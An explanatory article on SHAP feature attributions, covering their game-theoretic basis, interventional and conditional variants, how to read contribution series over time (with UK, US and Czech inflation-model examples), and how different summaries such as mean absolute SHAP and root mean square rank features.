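# Local and global SHAP summaries: feature contributions over time and overall importance rankings

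## What a SHAP value measures

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. For a single prediction, it gives each input variable, or feature, a number, and these numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and an average one. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. According to Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, it is now the most widely used way of explaining models in the sciences.

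When a model makes predictions for many dates, analysts summarise the SHAP values in two ways. They arrange each feature's values in date order to show when the feature pushed the output up or down. They also average the absolute values over all the dates to rank the features by overall importance. Interpreting either summary requires knowing exactly what a single SHAP value measures.

### Sharing out a joint result

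The idea comes from cooperative game theory, which studies groups whose members produce something together. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds among the members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this rule with a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who turn up that day.

Suppose Ana alone brings in 10, Ben alone brings in 20, the two together bring in 50, and an empty office brings in nothing. Ana adds 10 if she arrives first and 30 if Ben is already there. There is no reason to favour either order, so Shapley's rule averages the two amounts and gives Ana 20. Ben adds 20 if he arrives first and 40 if he arrives second, so he gets 30. The shares sum to 50, and the extra 20 that the pair earns only by working together is split evenly.

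With M players, the Shapley value of player j is

φ(j) = Σ p(S) · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ), with p(S) = |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out j, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of members in S. The difference is what j adds by joining S. The factorials in p(S) give a probability. If the players arrive in a random order, p(S) is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before j. With three players, j arrives first with probability 1/3, second after a particular other player with probability 1/6, and last with probability 1/3. The formula therefore averages a player's added effect over all the orders in which the players could arrive.

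Shapley proved that this average is the only rule with four properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, sets them out. The shares sum to the total. Interchangeable players get equal shares. A player who never adds anything gets zero. If a game is a weighted sum of two other games, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs. The core of the proof is that any game is a weighted sum of simple games, in each of which one fixed team earns 1 if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. In each simple game, the first three properties require that outsiders get zero and team members split the 1 equally. The weighted-sum property then determines the shares in every other game.

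### From players to features

SHAP treats the features as the players and one prediction as the amount to divide. v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in S are available. A model generally cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so SHAP fills in the absent features with values from **background data**, a reference sample of rows that often comes from the training set. In the most common version, the model runs once per background row, with the features in S at their actual values and the others copied from that row, and v(S) is the average of the outputs.

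With no features present, v is simply the average prediction over the background data. This is the **base value**. With all features present, v is the actual prediction. Write x(t) for the inputs on date t, f(x(t)) for the prediction, and φ(j,t) for the SHAP value of feature j on that date. Then

f(x(t)) = base value + φ(1,t) + φ(2,t) + … + φ(M,t)

This property is called **local accuracy**. It holds for any model because, whatever order the features are added in, their contributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the base value, and averaging over orders preserves that sum. Estimates from sampling may need a constraint or a correction to keep this property.

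The averaging matters when features interact. Sarpong and Commey take the model f = x1 · x2 at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. The feature added first contributes 0 and the one added second contributes 1, so averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/2. A method that used a single order would give one feature 1 and the other 0. The Saabas method for decision trees uses a single order, adding features in the order in which the tree splits on them. Its values sum to the prediction, but Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explainable AI for Trees* that changing a tree to depend more on a feature can lower that feature's Saabas value.

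A feature's SHAP value cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other features are present. Lundberg and Lee call this property consistency. They proved that, among explanations that add up one effect per feature, only Shapley values satisfy consistency, local accuracy and the rule that a missing feature gets zero.

This result fixes the shares once someone has chosen v, but it provides no basis for that choice.

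### Interventional and conditional SHAP

Two choices of v dominate in practice. Let X be a random row from the background distribution, x(S,t) the actual values on date t of the features in S, and R the remaining features. **Interventional SHAP** fills in the absent features independently of the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f( x(S,t), X(R) ) ]

**Conditional SHAP** fills them in in line with their correlations with the known ones:

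v(S) = E[ f(X) | X(S) = x(S,t) ]

Suppose a model uses height and weight to make a prediction for someone two metres tall. Interventional SHAP pairs that height with the weights of everyone in the background data, including some very light people. Conditional SHAP pairs it only with the weights of people about that tall. The two versions agree if the features are independent and generally differ otherwise.

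*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that shows how far apart interventional and conditional SHAP values can be. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it ignores x2. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they are always equal. When both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the base value is 1/2, so the SHAP values must sum to the difference, 1/2. Interventional SHAP assigns all of it to x1, while conditional SHAP assigns 1/4 to each feature because x2 gives the same information about the prediction as x1.

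Conditional SHAP can also give credit to a feature the model doesn't use when the data are real. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality on US health-survey records of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional SHAP still gave it credit because it correlates with some of the inputs.

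Whether a feature that cannot change the model's output should get a SHAP value of zero depends on the purpose. Janzing and colleagues think it should. Critics of interventional SHAP object that it runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, where the model's behaviour may be meaningless. Chen and colleagues (2020) argue that neither version is right in general, and support this with two experiments.

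In the first experiment, a model predicted loan defaults, and the researchers reset up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when interventional SHAP supplied the ranking. This is largely expected, because the model was a logistic regression, for which a feature's interventional value is exactly the amount by which resetting it to its mean changes the log-odds. The second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 near the top. The model was a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so spreading the credit back over the group helped. That spreading is probably useful to someone studying the genes, but not to someone who wants to know what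 the model does with its inputs.

Conditional SHAP is also hard to estimate in practice, because it requires the distribution of the absent features given the present ones, and data rarely contain enough matching rows. For example, hardly anyone else in a sample would match a height of 5.879 feet, a case from the 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues. Interventional SHAP requires only an average over background rows and is more widely used. From here on, "SHAP" means interventional SHAP unless otherwise stated.

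### A contribution is a distance from a reference

The linear model is the one case where the whole calculation fits on a line. Let f(x) = b + w(1)·x(1) + … + w(M)·x(M), with independent features. When feature j joins a group, its term changes from w(j) times its background mean to w(j) times its actual value, and no other term moves. The change is the same in every order, so there is nothing to average:

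φ(j,t) = w(j) · ( x(j,t) − mean of x(j) )

Interventional SHAP gives this formula even when the features are correlated. The base value is b plus the sum of each coefficient times its feature's mean. (Lundberg and Lee print b alone in their statement of the linear case, which by their own definition is right only if those mean terms sum to zero.)

For example, a model might predict a kiosk's daily ice-cream cone sales as 1100 + 10 × temperature − 2 × price, with temperature in degrees Celsius and price in cents. In the background data, the temperature averages 18 and the price 160, and the two vary independently. The base value is therefore 1100 + 180 − 320 = 960 cones. On 1 June, the temperature is 19 and the price is 190. Temperature contributes 10 × (19 − 18) = +10 cones, and price contributes −2 × (190 − 160) = −60 cones. Adding these contributions to the base value gives the model's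 prediction for the day, 960 + 10 − 60 = 910 cones.

Temperature's coefficient is five times as large as price's, but price moved the prediction six times as far because it was far from its usual level and temperature was not. On a day at exactly 18 degrees, the average, temperature would contribute zero whatever its coefficient. A small SHAP value on a given date may therefore mean only that the feature was near its average, even if the model is sensitive to it.

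Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's raw value still uses a reference, which is zero, and zero is often arbitrary. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues illustrates this with a linear model that has gender as an input. For the same man and the same prediction, gender gets a credit of 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if men are coded as 1. Measured from the mean, the credit is the same under both codings.

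### The table of contributions

Repeat the calculation for every date and the results fill a table, with one row per date and one column per feature. Here are three dates from the kiosk:

| Date | Temperature (°C) | Price (cents) | φ of temperature | φ of price | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 12 | 150 | −60 | +20 | 920 |
| 1 June | 19 | 190 | +10 | −60 | 910 |
| 1 July | 28 | 160 | +100 | 0 | 1060 |

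The two φ columns make up the table of contributions. Each row explains one prediction, because the base value of 960 plus the row's SHAP values equals the prediction on the right. Each column is a **contribution series**, the SHAP values of one feature in date order. Reducing a column to one number gives a global score for that feature, most often its mean absolute SHAP, which is the average size of the column's values, ignoring sign.

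The standard software, the SHAP library for Python, produces the same layout. For a model with a single output, its documentation describes a matrix with one row per sample and one column per feature, plus a base value called "expected_value". The contributions are in the units of the model output being explained. For a yes-or-no classifier built with XGBoost, a popular program for tree models, that output is by default the log-odds, not the probability. A contribution of +0.7 therefore roughly doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 50% to about 67%, but a probability of 1.8% only to about 3.6%.

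Computing v(S) for every group of features is practical only for models with few features, since twenty features already form more than a million groups. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, evaluates v(S) for a random sample of groups and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are present. The regression coefficients estimate the SHAP values. TreeSHAP works only for decision trees and sums of trees. It computes exact values quickly by working out how the different groups of features would lead to each leaf.

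TreeSHAP has two versions. By default, the SHAP library computes interventional values if the user supplies background data and otherwise uses a "path-dependent" version, which roughly approximates conditional SHAP. When a split uses an absent feature, the path-dependent version follows both branches and weights each by the proportion of training rows that went that way. Two analysts with the same trees can therefore get different SHAP values if only one of them supplies background data.

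### Effects on the output, not on the world

The word "interventional" can mislead, because the intervention changes the model's input rather than the real-world feature that the input represents. Janzing and colleagues explicitly separate the two, and their causal claim covers only the path from input to output. A SHAP value is causal in that narrow sense, since changing an input changes what the model returns. Any claim about the effect of changing the feature itself requires further assumptions about how the data came about. Sarpong and Commey observe that users of these methods rarely state such assumptions and even more rarely satisfy them.

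Suppose the kiosk owner charges more on festival days, when the streets are full, and the model has no input for festivals. The model may well learn that high prices go with high sales. The contribution series for price will then rise on every festival day. This describes the model correctly, but it doesn't mean that raising the price increases sales, and an owner who doubles the price on a quiet Tuesday will still sell fewer cones.

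## Reading contributions as a time series

In a chart of feature contributions over time, some features keep a forecast high for months while others account for all of its latest changes, and the two are easy to confuse.

### How analysts plot the series

Stacked bars are common in economics. Each date has one bar, with a coloured segment for each feature. Positive contributions stack upwards from the base value, negative ones stack downwards, and a line marks the prediction. For the kiosk on 1 May, a segment of 20 cones for price is above the base value of 960, and a segment of 60 for temperature is below it. The prediction equals the base value plus the upward segments minus the downward ones, so it is 920, which falls inside the bar rather than at either end. A tall bar can therefore accompany a prediction close to the base value. The force plot in the SHAP library draws the same kind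 of stack when the user supplies a table of SHAP values instead of a single row.

A single feature is hard to follow in a stacked plot because its segment starts wherever the one beneath it ends. Giving each feature its own line, measured from zero, makes it easier to follow. Lundberg and colleagues plotted such a line for a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. The line showed a feature's contribution to the model's error, so a positive value meant that the feature was hurting accuracy. About two thirds of the way into the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The line for room 6 moved from negative to positive at that point, which made the start of the swap much easier to see than in a plot of the model's overall error. Similar plots also exposed a temporary configuration problem that was already in the hospital's data.

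The time steps can be much shorter than a month. *Prediction of Acid-Base and Potassium Imbalances in Intensive Care Patients* (2023) plots the contributions of 40 clinical variables over 30 hours for one patient, so that doctors can spot periods that may need attention, such as periods of low blood pressure.

With that many features, a heat map is often easier to read. It has a row for each feature and a column for each instance, and the colour of each cell shows the SHAP value. SHAP's *heatmap plot* also draws the model's output above the cells and each feature's mean absolute SHAP value as a bar on the right, so it combines the series with the overall ranking. By default, it places instances with similar explanations next to each other, so an analyst who wants to read it from left to right as a history has to sort the instances by date.

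### What moved the prediction between two dates

Local accuracy holds on every date. For an earlier date s and a later date t, it gives

f(x(s)) = base value + φ(1,s) + … + φ(M,s)

f(x(t)) = base value + φ(1,t) + … + φ(M,t)

If the model and the background data are the same on both dates, so is the base value. Subtracting the first line from the second removes it:

f(x(t)) − f(x(s)) = [φ(1,t) − φ(1,s)] + … + [φ(M,t) − φ(M,s)]

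The change in the prediction therefore equals the sum of the changes in the contributions. Refitting the model between the two dates can also change the base value, and it can change the contributions even if every input stays the same.

Suppose that on 2 July the kiosk is as warm as on 1 July, at 28 degrees, but the owner cuts the price from 160 to 140 cents:

| | 1 July | 2 July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
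| φ of temperature | +100 | +100 | 0 |
| φ of price | 0 | +40 | +40 |
| Prediction | 1060 | 1100 | +40 |

The prediction for 2 July is 140 cones above the base value, and temperature accounts for 100 of them. The rise since the day before, however, is entirely due to price. The main reason the forecast is high is therefore different from the reason it went up.

A forecast can also rise because a negative contribution ends. Between 1 June and 1 July, the prediction rose by 150 cones, from 910 to 1060. Temperature's contribution went from +10 to +100, and price's went from −60 to 0. The change in price's contribution accounts for 60 of the 150 cones, even though price has no segment in the bar for 1 July.

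In a linear model, the change in a feature's contribution is its coefficient times the change in its value. The background mean cancels out, so the choice of reference does not affect the explanation of a change. In a model with interactions, a feature's contribution can also change when its own value stays the same but another feature's value changes.

*Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) avoids this by explaining the change directly. The method takes the earlier date as the reference, switches the inputs one at a time from their old values to their new ones, and averages each input's effect over all the orders of switching. An input that did not change gets exactly zero, so if a person's wage rises between two years while their education stays the same, education gets no credit for the rise. If the model was also replaced, the method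 can treat that as one more switch and give it its own share of the change.

The drawback is that results for successive periods need not add up to the result for the whole span. Take f = x1 · x2 again, starting from (0, 0). If x1 rises to 1, the output stays at 0 and neither input gets credit. If x2 then rises to 1, the output rises to 1 and x2 gets all the credit. But explaining the move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in a single step gives each input 1/2. Differences between SHAP values always add up over time, because the values on the dates in between cancel. They are therefore better for a chart with many dates, while the direct method is probably better for comparing two particular dates.

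### UK inflation from 1989 to 2024

In *Blockwise Boosted Inflation* (2025), Bank of England economists Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger applied this kind of reading to British consumer prices. Their model predicts the next month's inflation, at an annual rate, from 54 monthly indicators. Each indicator enters with its current value and its values one and two months earlier, so its total contribution is the sum of three series.

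The model is a long sequence of small decision trees, called boosted trees, each of which learns to correct the errors left by the trees before it. Every tree belongs to one of five blocks and uses only that block's indicators. One block describes the slow-moving trend of inflation, with inputs such as wage growth, services prices and inflation expectations. The others cover global demand, domestic demand, global supply and domestic supply. Training starts from a prediction of 2%, the Bank's inflation target. Each round adds one tree per block, scaled down to 2% of its output so that no single tree has much influence.

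Many indicators of economic activity appear in both a demand block and a supply block. To separate the two roles, the economists allowed activity to affect inflation only positively in the demand blocks and only negatively in the supply blocks. Without these constraints, the economic activity block misses the downward pull of weak demand during the 2008 financial crisis and follows slower cycles instead.

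The study reports contributions for blocks and for the indicators within them. The coloured bars in its main chart show the block contributions. A block's contribution in a given month is the sum of the scaled outputs of its trees, so the prediction equals 2% plus the five block contributions. This requires no Shapley values because the blocks never interact. Since indicators within a block do interact, the economists calculated Shapley values for them tree by tree and added these up within each block.

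Block contributions are measured from the 2% target and Shapley values usually from the mean prediction, so their zero points generally differ. Suppose the trend block's trees add 0.5 percentage points on average and 1.2 points in a particular month. The block's bar is 1.2 points high that month, but the Shapley values of its indicators sum to 0.7. Changes between two months are the same on both scales because the constant 0.5-point offset cancels.

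The chart also comes from many fitted models. For cross-validation, the economists split the sample into ten parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other nine. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results. The block contributions still add up because every fit starts from 2%, but a little of the movement between two months may come from differences between fits.

### What the series show for 2021 to 2024

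The contribution of global supply rose sharply in 2021 and 2022 and was the main source of the initial surge in inflation. The surge spread to domestic supply, mostly through food and goods prices, and both supply contributions faded during 2023. Domestic demand added strongly to inflation from 2021 to mid-2023, largely because of a tight labour market. The contribution of the trend block rose later, as households came to expect higher inflation. It fell only slowly in 2024, according to Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger in *Boosted inflation*, a blog article on an earlier version of the model.

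Distinguishing between what holds a forecast up and what moves it helps explain the prediction during 2023. The shrinking supply contributions pulled it down, while the trend contribution, which had built up late, helped keep it from falling faster. Someone who looked only at the largest segment in each bar would miss this.

Actual inflation was higher than the prediction for part of 2022 and early 2023. No segment covers that gap, because the contributions add up to the prediction, not to actual inflation.

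Buckmann and colleagues plotted each indicator's Shapley values against the indicator's own values, instead of against the date, to see how its effect depended on its level. Households' expectations for inflation over the next year had little effect below 4%. Above that level, their contribution rose steadily, and British expectations stayed above 4% until late 2023. The labour market indicators had a similar nonlinear effect. In 2022, when unemployment was below 5% and vacancies were unusually high relative to the number of unemployed people, the contributions of these indicators rose from near zero to between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points. They weakened in 2023 and had largely flattened out by late 2024.

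An indicator can make a large contribution because its value is extreme or because the model responds more steeply at that level. To distinguish the two, the economists replaced the trees in one block at a time with a linear model, which has the same slope everywhere. In the labour market block (from a version of the model that separates it from the rest of domestic demand), the switch made a substantial difference in both the early 1990s and the recent episode, so the steeper response mattered there. In the supply blocks, the switch made little difference in recent years. An index of global supply-chain pressure had hardly any effect before the pandemic and a strong one in 2021 and 2022, but much of that increase seems to come from how far the index rose.

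### The same indicators, averaged

The study also gives each indicator's mean absolute Shapley value, once for the whole sample and once for 2021 to 2024. Households' short-term expectations are the main driver of the trend block on average, and they dominated its recent rise even more than earlier ones. Financial markets' longer-term expectations, by contrast, had strong effects in the early 1990s, before the Bank had an inflation target, and have had little effect since. A single average over 36 years combines these two periods.

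Averaging over the whole sample can give a low rank to an indicator that contributes heavily for only a short time. The four years from 2021 to 2024 make up 48 of the 432 months from 1989 to 2024, or one ninth. If an indicator's contributions average 0.30 points in size in those four years and 0.02 points in all the others, its score for the whole sample is about 0.05. It therefore ranks below an indicator that contributes 0.06 points every month.

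The supply-chain index comes closest to being an important indicator that looks minor on average, since nearly all of its effect falls within two years. It isn't a clear case, though, because the economists use these same averages to list supply-chain pressures among the main drivers of the global supply block. The average does hide the timing of the effect. The ratio of vacancies to unemployment is a milder example. It was a key signal in the recent episode but mattered less in the early 1990s, when low unemployment relative to its trend accounted for the labour market's contribution.

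### How far to trust the sizes

The size of each block's contribution depends partly on the order in which the blocks are trained. In the main version, this order is random in every round. When the economists instead trained 100 trees for the trend block before any others, the trend contribution grew substantially and the demand and supply contributions shrank. Training the global blocks first made the global demand and supply contributions larger and the domestic and trend contributions smaller.

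This happens because each tree learns from the errors that remain. If two blocks contain overlapping information, the model learns it from whichever block comes first. Shapley values average over feature orders, but this does not remove the effect of training order, because they divide up the output of a model that is already trained. The overall prediction and the timing of the rises and falls hardly depended on the training order. It is therefore safer to say that the supply contribution peaked before the trend contribution than to say exactly how many points each added.

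The contributions also reflect hindsight, because the main chart uses the whole sample, including the surge itself. When the economists trained the model only on data from before each forecast, it predicted too little inflation during the surge. The shortfall came from domestic demand and global supply, whose contributions were smaller than in the main chart. An analyst using the model in 2021 would have seen these smaller contributions.

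The authors describe their model as "predictive rather than fully structural". The sign constraints make its blocks resemble demand and supply, but they do not identify the underlying economic shocks. A large supply contribution in 2022 means that the supply indicators raised the model's forecast. It does not establish whether inflation would have stayed low without the supply disruptions.

### Trend inflation in the United States

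A slow-moving output makes the gap between holding and moving even wider. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π\**, estimates the persistent part of US inflation from 1970 to 2025. Each month, a neural network converts 122 economic indicators into a single number, τ(t), which is the level of trend inflation that the month's conditions imply. The trend then moves a small step towards it:

trend(t) = 0.995 · trend(t−1) + 0.005 · τ(t)

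Montes-Galdón, an economist at the European Central Bank, sorts the indicators into nine groups and divides τ(t) among them with Shapley values. Nine groups form only 512 combinations, few enough to evaluate them all and compute the values exactly. The reference point sets every indicator to its sample median. Each month, a group's contribution to the trend keeps 99.5% of its previous value and adds 0.5% of the group's new Shapley value, which is the same rule the trend follows. An effect from a single month takes about 138 months to shrink by half, so a group's contribution may be large today because of conditions that ended years ago.

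In place of a fixed base value, the decomposition has the path that the trend would follow with all indicators at their medians. The study publishes the contributions to the change in the trend from January 2019 to two later dates: March 2022, when one version of the trend peaked, and June 2022. Subtracting one set from the other gives the contributions to the change in between, in percentage points:

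| Group | January 2019 to March 2022 | January 2019 to June 2022 | March to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.08 | +1.62 | −0.46 |
| Real activity | +1.45 | +1.38 | −0.07 |
| Money and credit | +0.49 | +0.62 | +0.13 |
| Interest and exchange rates | +0.24 | −0.29 | −0.53 |
| Housing | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.03 |
| Prices | +0.08 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| Other groups | +0.49 | +0.38 | −0.11 |
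| Path at the medians | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Change in the trend | +5.12 | +4.06 | −1.06 |

In June 2022, employment was still the largest contributor to the rise since 2019. But it had been lowering the trend since March, and only interest and exchange rates had lowered it more.

Montes-Galdón applies the same arithmetic to seven episodes, each running from one turning point of the trend to the next: the Great Inflation of the 1970s, the disinflation of the early 1980s, the calm decades that followed, the financial crisis, the 2010s, and the rise and fall after the pandemic. In the disinflation, the trend fell by 10 to 11 points, and interest and exchange rates made the largest contribution in all four model versions shown, between −3.2 and −5.0 points. A nearly flat output can result from large contributions that cancel. In the 2010s, the trend changed by less than 2 points, but housing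 subtracted between 4.9 and 8.5 points and the other groups together added about as much.

Exact Shapley values do not settle which group was responsible. Montes-Galdón also used two network designs to estimate a forward-looking trend, the one that best predicts inflation over the following year. The first network uses only the current month's indicators, while the second also averages over recent months. Real activity's contribution to the post-pandemic rise was 1.95 points in the first network and 0.66 in the second, while the contribution of money and credit went from 0.66 to 2.78. Both decompositions add up exactly, and neither network forecast inflation significantly better than the other in that period. The paper treats the disagreement as uncertainty about the model and calls the contributions "merely statistical attributions".

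The choice of reference had a smaller effect. Using the indicators' averages for 2010 to 2019 instead of their medians changed no group's contribution to the rise by more than 0.52 points. In a linear model, these contributions would not have changed at all, so the sensitivity comes from the network's curvature and interactions.

### Charts of shares

Some charts drop the sign of the contributions. In *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation*, Blaha, Botka and colleagues (2026) built a model for the Czech National Bank that uses 72 indicators to estimate a range of possible inflation rates. They mainly explain the 95th percentile of that range, which inflation should exceed only 5% of the time, and they use it to measure the risk of high inflation.

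They measure contributions from zero instead of from an average forecast, and draw the reference values for missing indicators from 2005 to 2019. This keeps the reference the same even though they retrain the model every month as new data arrive. For each date, they divide the absolute value of each contribution by the total for all indicators and add up the shares by group.

Shares don't show the direction of the contributions or, because they always sum to 100%, their overall size. At the kiosk on 1 May, temperature contributes −60 and price +20, which gives shares of 75% and 25%. On 2 July, they contribute +100 and +40, which gives shares of 71% and 29%. The two dates would look almost identical in a chart of shares, although the predictions are 920 and 1100 cones. A group's share can also rise just because the other contributions have shrunk.

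In the Czech chart, indicators of domestic economic activity have the largest share from 2012 to 2017, and the share of foreign influences grows before the pandemic. Inflation expectations dominate at the peak of the surge. Since 2023, activity and producer prices have taken larger shares again. For the 5th percentile, which measures the risk of low inflation, producer prices and activity have the largest shares for most of the period.

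Commodity and energy indicators have only a modest share during the surge. This is surprising, because the bank's separate forecasts for each category of prices show fuel as the largest source of high-inflation risk in some of those months. Blaha and colleagues suggest that the measures of expectations already reflect commodity prices, among other things, so SHAP assigns them some of the contribution that would otherwise go to the commodity indicators. The small share for energy is therefore weak evidence that energy prices mattered little.

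## From many contributions to one ranking

To rank features, analysts usually reduce each contribution series to its **mean absolute SHAP**. Over T dates, feature j scores

I(j) = ( |φ(j,1)| + |φ(j,2)| + … + |φ(j,T)| ) / T

For the kiosk's first three dates, temperature scores (60 + 10 + 100) / 3, or about 57 cones, and price scores (20 + 60 + 0) / 3, or about 27. On average, temperature moved the prediction about 57 cones up or down from the base value. It therefore ranks first, although price had the larger effect on 1 June.

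Without the absolute values, temperature's −60 in May would cancel most of its +100 in July, and its average would be only 17. Ignoring the sign prevents this, but the score then doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Like every summary in this section, it also doesn't show when the contributions occurred, because shuffling the dates leaves it unchanged.

### Ten weeks, several rankings

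Other summaries can order the same features quite differently. Suppose a model is additive, meaning that each feature's effect on the output does not depend on the other features. Over ten weeks, its three features make these contributions:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
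| C | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

Six summaries of these contributions give:

| Summary | Question it answers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | How large is the effect on average? | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Signed mean | Did the feature raise or lower predictions on balance? | 0 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Root mean square | How large is the effect, if large effects count for more? | 1.0 | 2.53 | 0.9 |
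| Standard deviation | How much does the effect vary? | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Range | How far apart are the highest and lowest effects? | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Share of weeks in first place | How often is the effect the largest of all? | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Each feature comes first in at least one row. Mean absolute SHAP puts A first and B last. The root mean square (the square root of the average squared contribution) puts B first because B's one active week adds 64 to the sum of squares, while A's ten weeks add only 10 in total. Someone planning for ordinary weeks should probably look at A, but someone preparing for the most extreme week should look at B.

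C ranks first only by signed mean. Unlike the other summaries, the features' signed means can be added to the base value to give the average prediction for the period. Here they sum to 1.7, so the average prediction over the ten weeks is 1.7 above the base value. In an additive model, however, every feature's signed mean over the whole background data is exactly zero, so the signed mean is useful only for comparing some other set of dates with the background.

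*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses the size of the signed mean, alongside the mean absolute value, to choose which parts of a time series a classifier should keep. It aims to give less weight to features whose contributions have mixed signs, because their role is seen as uncertain. This makes less sense for a seasonal forecast, where a feature's contributions can have mixed signs even though its role is clear. Temperature, for example, raises the kiosk's predictions in summer and lowers them in winter.

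The standard deviation measures each contribution from the feature's own average instead of from zero. The two are linked by a simple identity:

(root mean square)² = (signed mean)² + (standard deviation)²

For B, this is 6.4 = 0.64 + 5.76. For C, the standard deviation is zero, because C adds 0.9 to every prediction and explains none of the change between weeks. With another background, C could contribute nothing, as a later section shows. An analyst who wants to know what makes a forecast change should therefore look at the standard deviation as well as the mean absolute value.

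A single week determines B's range, and that week might be a data error. A more robust version is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a feature's contributions. If B reached 8 in four weeks out of a hundred and stayed at 0 in the rest, its range would still be 8, but its percentile range would be 0.

With many features, analysts can count how often a feature ranks in the top three instead of how often it ranks first. Both counts don't reflect how large the contributions are. Feature A would still rank first in 90% of weeks if feature B's one large contribution were 800 instead of 8.

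### The case for squaring

The best argument for the root mean square comes from linear models, which already have a trusted measure of importance. In *CIMLA*, Dibaeinia and Sinha (2023) use the root mean square to look for genes whose regulation differs between two groups, such as people with and without Alzheimer's disease. They train one model per group, subtract one model's SHAP values from the other's for each cell, and take the root mean square of the differences.

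Their reasoning starts from the formula for a linear model with independent features, φ(j,t) = w(j) · (x(j,t) − mean of x(j)). Squaring this, averaging over the data and taking the root gives

root mean square of φ(j) = |w(j)| · standard deviation of x(j)

If the features are standardised to a standard deviation of 1, the result is |w(j)|, the size of the coefficient. Statisticians commonly use this number to compare features in a linear model.

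Mean absolute SHAP is |w(j)| times the feature's average distance from its mean, which depends on the shape of the distribution even after standardising. For a standardised feature, this distance is 1 if the feature is yes-or-no and "yes" half the time, about 0.8 if it is bell-shaped, and only about 0.2 if it is yes-or-no and "yes" 1% of the time. Two features with the same standardised coefficient can therefore differ fivefold in mean absolute SHAP, and the rare one always ranks lower.

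This argument justifies the choice only for linear models. Other models have no single coefficient to recover, and Dibaeinia and Sinha extend the choice to them by analogy. Squaring also gives a mistyped value more influence on the ranking.

Squared SHAP values do have a statistical advantage. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, developed the first confidence intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared SHAP value. They study the true average relationship between features and outcome, which analysts must estimate with a model. Because errors in that model affect the score, Whitehouse et al. add correction terms that cancel most of their effect.

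The corrections require a smooth function, but the absolute value has a corner at zero. Many contributions may be exactly zero, because a feature can be irrelevant for part of the population. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace |φ| with |φ| · tanh(β|φ|), which is smooth at zero and almost equal to |φ| elsewhere. As the sample grows, β must grow fast enough for the approximation error to vanish, but more slowly than the square root of the sample size. Squared values need no smoothing. Both intervals assume independent observations, so they do not apply directly to monthly data, where one month resembles the next.

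Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, doubts that averaging SHAP values is a reasonable way to measure importance. For example, a course's importance to a student's average grade is its number of credits, while its SHAP value measures how far the student's result in that course raised or lowered the average compared with other students. Främling proposes measuring importance by varying one input across its whole range, with the others fixed, and dividing the resulting range of outputs by the full range the model can produce.

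That measures how much a feature could change the output, whereas mean absolute SHAP measures how much it did change it in the data. For a record of past forecasts, the second quantity is usually the relevant one. In the linear case, the root mean square also meets much of the objection, since it recovers the coefficient. (SAGE, a measure covered later, credits features for reducing the model's error instead.)

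### Beeswarm plots and rare effects

A beeswarm plot shows every SHAP value instead of reducing each feature to a single number. Each feature has a row, with one dot per instance. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, its colour shows whether the feature's own value was high or low, and dots at the same position pile up. In the ten-week example, A would appear as two piles at −1 and +1, B as a pile at zero with one dot far to the right, and C as a single pile at 0.9.

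Lundberg and colleagues used the plot in 2019 to show what a bar chart of averages leaves out. Their model used 79 features to predict the risk of death for 14,407 Americans who were examined in a health survey between 1971 and 1974 and followed until 1992. Its output was the logarithm of the risk relative to a baseline. Age mattered most, followed by sex. Being a man rather than a woman added about 0.6 to the output, which multiplies the risk by about 1.8 and has the same effect as being roughly seven years older.

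Blood protein had a low average score, but high blood protein greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people, whose dots formed a long tail to the right. Many other medical measurements had similar tails, always on the side of higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues argue that this is because an abnormal measurement can signal many ways to die early, but there are few ways to live abnormally long.

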